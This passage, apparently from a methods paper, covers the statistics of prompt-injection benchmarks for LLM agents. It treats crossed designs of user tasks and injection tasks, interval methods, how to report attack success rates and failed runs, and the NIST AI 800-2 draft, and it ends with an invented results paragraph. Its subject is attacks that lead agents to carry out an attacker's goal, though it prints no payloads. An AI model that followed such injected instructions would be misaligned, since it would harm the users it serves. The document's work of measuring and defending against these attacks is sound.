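2. Which factors are crossed and which are nested. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, tested 400 cases from Agent Security Bench. Each pairs one of ten scenarios with one of 40 attacker tools written for that scenario, so the benchmark has 400 different attacks. A crossed design with ten scenarios and 40 attacks would also have 400 rows. If scenarios had a 10% share of the variance and attacks 30%, the effective size would be about 82 for the nested design and 53 for the crossed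 one.

3. The population that the score describes. The evaluator should say whether the user tasks and attacks are fixed or stand for others, and how somebody could produce more of them. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, define theirs with a program that randomly rewrites a code repository without changing what the code does. Anyone can draw new variants from it. The population of programming problems is less clear, since the variants come from 54 selected problems. Few attack benchmarks could give such an exact definition, but "injection tasks written by three security engineers in one week" is already more informative than "realistic attacks".

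4. The number of runs per cell, and whether the evaluator averaged them or counted the best or worst. Without repeats, nobody can calculate an interval for the existing cases that includes only run noise.

5. The interval method and its clustering units. "A 95% bootstrap interval" is too vague, because its width depends heavily on whether the evaluator resampled runs or whole tasks.

6. The variance components, with their uncertainty and their scale (probability or log-odds). Future designers can use them to choose a grid, and evaluators with few attacks can combine them with their own estimates.

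7. Success rates for each injection task and each user task, with their denominators. An ASR of 20% can mean that every attack works occasionally or that one attack in five always works, and these call for different defenses. *SeClaw* (2026) counts how many different attack targets the agent reached as well as how many samples succeeded. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) gives exact counts by category and treats them as descriptions instead of precise rankings. The caution is justified. In its repeated runs, 27 of 30 categories varied by at most one success, but 60 cases spread over 30 categories average only two each.

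8. How the evaluator handled zeros and failed runs. A score of zero needs an upper bound that names the units it counts. It may also have nothing to do with security. Bounite and Iklassov found that Agent Security Bench reported an ASR of 0% when the model server had rejected every request, and they propose a third verdict for inconclusive runs. Among the decreases in ASR that they could attribute to a defense, 35% to 69% of the stopped attacks ended without the agent calling any tool. The report should therefore also say how often the agent completed the user's task.

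9. The outcome of every run, with labels for its tasks, attack and template. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that such data allow researchers to check which items remain informative and what a benchmark measures. In a crossed evaluation they also let a reader change the clustering units or run a paired test, which published averages usually don't allow. If publishing the attacks would help attackers or let developers train on them, the evaluator can release the outcomes with anonymous task labels.

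The record should also contain the exact software settings. Bounite and Iklassov changed only Python's hash seed, which can affect the order of a list of tools, and up to 17% of an agent's verdicts changed. The ASR moved by at most five points because many of these changes canceled out. It differed by up to 19 points between two ways of sorting the tools. Repeating a run with the same seed and sorting rule would not have revealed either effect.

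### NIST AI 800-2 and other guidance

The closest official guidance is NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. NIST released an initial public draft on January 30, 2026 and took comments until March 31 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). In early December 2026, the news list of NIST's AI center included no final version.

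Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes and discusses many of the draft's practices. The draft recommends that evaluators define their objectives, analyze uncertainty and qualify their claims. It also suggests that they consider publishing item-level results alongside averages, and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. These recommendations cover much of the list above, including the claimed population and the released data.

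The draft names two sources of variation: randomness in the model's output and the hypothetical sampling of test items. This description fits a benchmark made of separate questions. In an agent benchmark that crosses tasks with attacks, the second source consists of user tasks, injection tasks and their interaction. An evaluator who treats each pair of tasks as a separate test item will get the naive interval or something close to it. The draft also warns that an analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format, and attack templates are one such factor.

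The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement, and they use five runs per task themselves. Five runs help distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. But if the goal is to estimate vulnerability to new attacks, the same money would usually be better spent on writing more attacks.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends diverse test items, power analysis, and a number of items and trials that balances statistical power against cost. It doesn't cover agent evaluations, red teaming or the interpretation of results, but it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents and refers readers to the AI 800-2 draft, among other sources, for details. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviews 730 recommendations from 52 studies, but the review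 doesn't cover agent testing. Neither document therefore settles which clustering units an agent evaluation should use.

### Cost, complexity and wide intervals

Most items on the reporting list take almost no extra work, since the evaluation software already records which tasks each run used. Writing enough attacks takes the most effort. An evaluator who can write only six can still report an interval for those six and limit the claim to them.

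A small team may also find mixed models and two-way clustering too complicated. If a suite has many more user tasks than injection tasks, the team can instead calculate one success rate per injection task and apply a t interval to those rates. This leaves out the user-task term, which hardly matters in the 40×6 illustration. In the 9×27 grid, however, that term makes up 45% of the variance, and omitting it would make the standard error about 26% too small.

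A more serious objection is that wide intervals can hide real differences, so a developer could dismiss a dangerous decline in security as statistically insignificant. *BudgetBench* (2026), which compares memory methods for agents, warns that an interval containing zero "establishes neither equality nor equivalence". A developer who claims that an update is no less secure should show that the interval for the change excludes any increase in ASR that would matter to users.

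Paired comparisons also help, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends reporting intervals for the differences. For the two agents in the illustration above, the interval for a 20-point difference could exclude zero even though the agents' separate intervals overlap.

Small effects on existing cases are measurable too. Bounite and Iklassov added an artificial three-point defense effect to results from Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model. McNemar's test on single runs detected it in 29.5% of simulated comparisons. When they averaged each system's runs over six random tool orders and then applied a randomization test, they detected it in all 2,000. This precision applies to the same 400 cases, which are the right population for checking whether a software change had an effect.

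### A model results paragraph

The following paragraph describes an invented evaluation of one agent. All of its numbers are illustrative.

> The agent carried out the attacker's goal in 120 of 480 runs, an attack success rate of 25%. The evaluation crossed 12 user tasks with 20 injection tasks in a simulated office, using one attack template and two runs per pair. Three security engineers wrote the injection tasks. For new user tasks and new injection tasks by the same engineers, the 95% interval is 12% to 38%, calculated from the mean squares for both kinds of task with Satterthwaite's degrees of freedom. For the existing 240 pairs, where only run noise counts, the interval is 23% to 27%. On the probability scale, user tasks account for 5% of the variance, injection tasks for 30%, their interaction for 26% and run noise for 39%, which gives an effective sample size of 48. The standard deviation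 between injection tasks is 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 17 to 36. The attack succeeded in 0 to 20 of the 24 runs for each injection task, and in 3 to 18 of the 40 runs for each user task. Five injection tasks never succeeded. For each of these five, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate with new user tasks is 22%, if the 12 user tasks are counted as independent trials. Without an attack, the agent completed 10 of the 12 user tasks in both runs. The evaluators repeated nine runs that ended in server errors. The score does not cover other templates or attackers who adapt to the agent. The released data give the outcome, task labels and software settings for every run.

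Treating the 480 runs as independent would give an interval of 21% to 29%. That is too wide for conclusions about the existing task-attack pairs, and less than a third as wide as it should be for conclusions about new tasks and attacks.
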